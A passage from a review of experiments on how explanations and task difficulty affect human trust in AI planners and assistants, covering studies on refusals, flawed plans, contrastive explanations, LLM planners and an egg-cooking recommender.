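The explanation didn't prevent the initial drop, but players who received it had almost fully recovered their trust by the end (p = 0.026 for the final difference). A single rating right after the refusal would have missed most of this benefit. Webb and colleagues didn't vary the game's difficulty, though. "I'm busy" is also rather curt, so a politer refusal without a reason might have lowered trust less.

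This matters for long missions because a planner with many goals will often have to rank one request below another. If a dispatcher asks a truck to turn around and the planner refuses, explaining the true reason may not help much at that moment, but it could affect how the dispatcher treats the next plan.

### Everyday plans, sound and flawed

*Plan-Then-Execute* compares six particular tasks, some simple and some complex, but it doesn't test complexity itself. The researchers classed a task as complex if its description involved many separate actions and details. The table covers the 127 people who couldn't edit the language model's plans. The range in the last column spans two groups, one that could correct the assistant while it carried out the plan and one that couldn't.

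| Task | Complexity | Plan | People who trusted it | Plans that led to the right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an alarm | Simple | Sound | 95% | 89–95% |
| Booking flights | Simple | Sound | 86% | 91–98% |
| Planning a holiday | Complex | Sound | 81% | 6–23% |
| Exchanging currency | Simple | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card | Complex | Flawed | 84% | 72–78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Complex | Flawed | 94% | 42–44% |

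Most people trusted every plan, sound or flawed. On simple tasks, the sound plans got a little more trust than the flawed one. On complex tasks, both flawed plans got more trust than the sound one. This resembles the reversal that Fan and colleagues found, but the complex tasks included only one sound plan, so it could easily be a coincidence. All the flawed plans were also for tasks that people considered risky, while all the sound ones were for safer tasks.

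Another difficulty, shown in the last column, is that the researchers asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome but marked their answers by the quality of the plan. The holiday plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an unsuitable itinerary when it carried the plan out, so many people who trusted it were wrong about the outcome. Many who trusted the credit-card plan were right about the outcome, because that plan usually worked despite a flaw.

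Letting users edit plans made their trust less accurate on only one of the experiment's six tasks, setting an alarm. On that task, 94–97% of people judged the plan correctly when they couldn't edit it, compared with 80–90% when they could. Their edits sometimes spoiled the plan, so some people may have been trusting their own mistakes. Setting an alarm was a simple task, so this result doesn't suggest that involving users is worse for harder ones. Averaged over all six tasks, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, whether or not they could edit it.

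### Pancakes and rescue drones

Winikoff tested explanations for two machines, a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue. The analysis covered 104 people in three groups. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. Everyone read three short scenarios about the robot and then three about the drone.

| Median trust, out of 5 | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
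|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full explanation | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |
| No explanation | 3.33 | 3.5 |

People trusted both machines significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). The paper is inconsistent about the order of the two medians for full explanations, but this result holds either way. Neither kind of explanation increased trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were also less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suggests that explanations that are too long or complicated may reduce trust.

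Treating the drone as the harder task and looking for a change between the columns is unreliable, if only because the medians are inconsistent. In one order, the advantage of contrastive over full explanations is 0.5 for both machines, while in the other it doubles from 0.33 to 0.67.

Even if the figures were consistent, the comparison wouldn't test the effect of complexity. The drone rescue and breakfast scenarios also differ in stakes and familiarity, and people always saw the drone second. The full explanations were longer for the drone, with four to seven reasons instead of three to five. Winikoff describes both sets of scenarios as simple, and each question concerned a single action.

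Winikoff's scenarios also included no bad decisions by the machine, so the experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations would have raised trust in a less trustworthy one.

### Correct plans and perfect eggs

People's trust in a language-model planner may depend more on whether its plans are correct than on whether it explains them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 30 people judged plans for a robot that carried balls between rooms. A conventional planner was always right, while a language model was right half the time. Before learning whether each plan was correct, people gave the conventional planner an average trust rating of 5.68 out of 7 and the language model 3.97. Afterwards, the gap widened, with averages of 6.27 and 3.85. Adding explanations to the language model's plans did not significantly change trust.

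People with explanations judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 for people without them (p = 0.020). However, the explanation revealed whether the plan was correct before people had to accept or reject it, while people without explanations had to decide before finding out. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that explanations helped anyone evaluate a plan. People who had been told the answer still got about one decision in eight wrong.

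The problems were all of similar difficulty, and people could trace the robot's moves themselves. Correctness can affect trust only if users can recognise it or find out about it later. It may therefore not matter as much for plans that are too long to trace as it did here.

In another experiment, explanations did raise trust. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 people adjusted a simulated machine to produce perfect soft-boiled eggs. An AI recommended settings that weren't quite right. People first cooked three eggs with the recommendations alone, then three more with an explanation as a chart, rules or ordinary sentences. Their average total score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, with no significant difference between the formats.

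The share of eggs cooked perfectly also rose, from 29% to 54%. Everyone first did the tasks without explanations, so practice may have contributed to both improvements, and people may have trusted the system more just because they were succeeding. Besides giving reasons, the explanations showed which settings to change, and the rules and sentences also gave a narrow range to try. Chakraborty and colleagues have good evidence that this advice was useful, but not that any explanation of a plan will raise trust.

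### Which conclusions survive

The next table separates the experiments that varied difficulty from those that compared different tasks or kept to one level.

| Experiment | Difficulty | Comparison of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* | Three sizes of maze | Path or no path |
| Fan and colleagues | Three levels of question | Sound or misleading, along with the answer |
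| Guo and colleagues | Three levels of the same task | None |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | One room or several | Four messages after a failure |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | Six different tasks | None |
| Winikoff | Two different machines | Full, contrastive or none |
| *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* | One level | Explanation or none |
| Webb and colleagues | One level | Reason or no reason |
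| Chakraborty and colleagues | Not varied | None, then one of three formats |

The best-supported conclusion is that people get worse at rejecting wrong answers as tasks get harder. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones, and the trust ratings Fan and colleagues collected changed in the same direction. Neither experiment used a planner, but the likely cause is that people can't check the answer themselves, which applies equally to plans.

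An explanation can counteract this if it makes mistakes easy to see. Two experiments on large mazes support this conclusion, but nobody has shown it for long plans, where mistakes are harder to display. Only the maze experiments both varied difficulty and compared giving people an explanation with giving them none.

Trust doesn't consistently rise or fall with difficulty. Guo and colleagues found more trust on harder tasks, while Mangalindan and colleagues found slightly less willingness to delegate. Explanations don't consistently raise trust either. They did in the egg experiment, but not significantly in Winikoff's experiment or the one with language-model planners, and none of the three varied difficulty. It is still unclear whether contrastive explanations become more valuable on longer missions.
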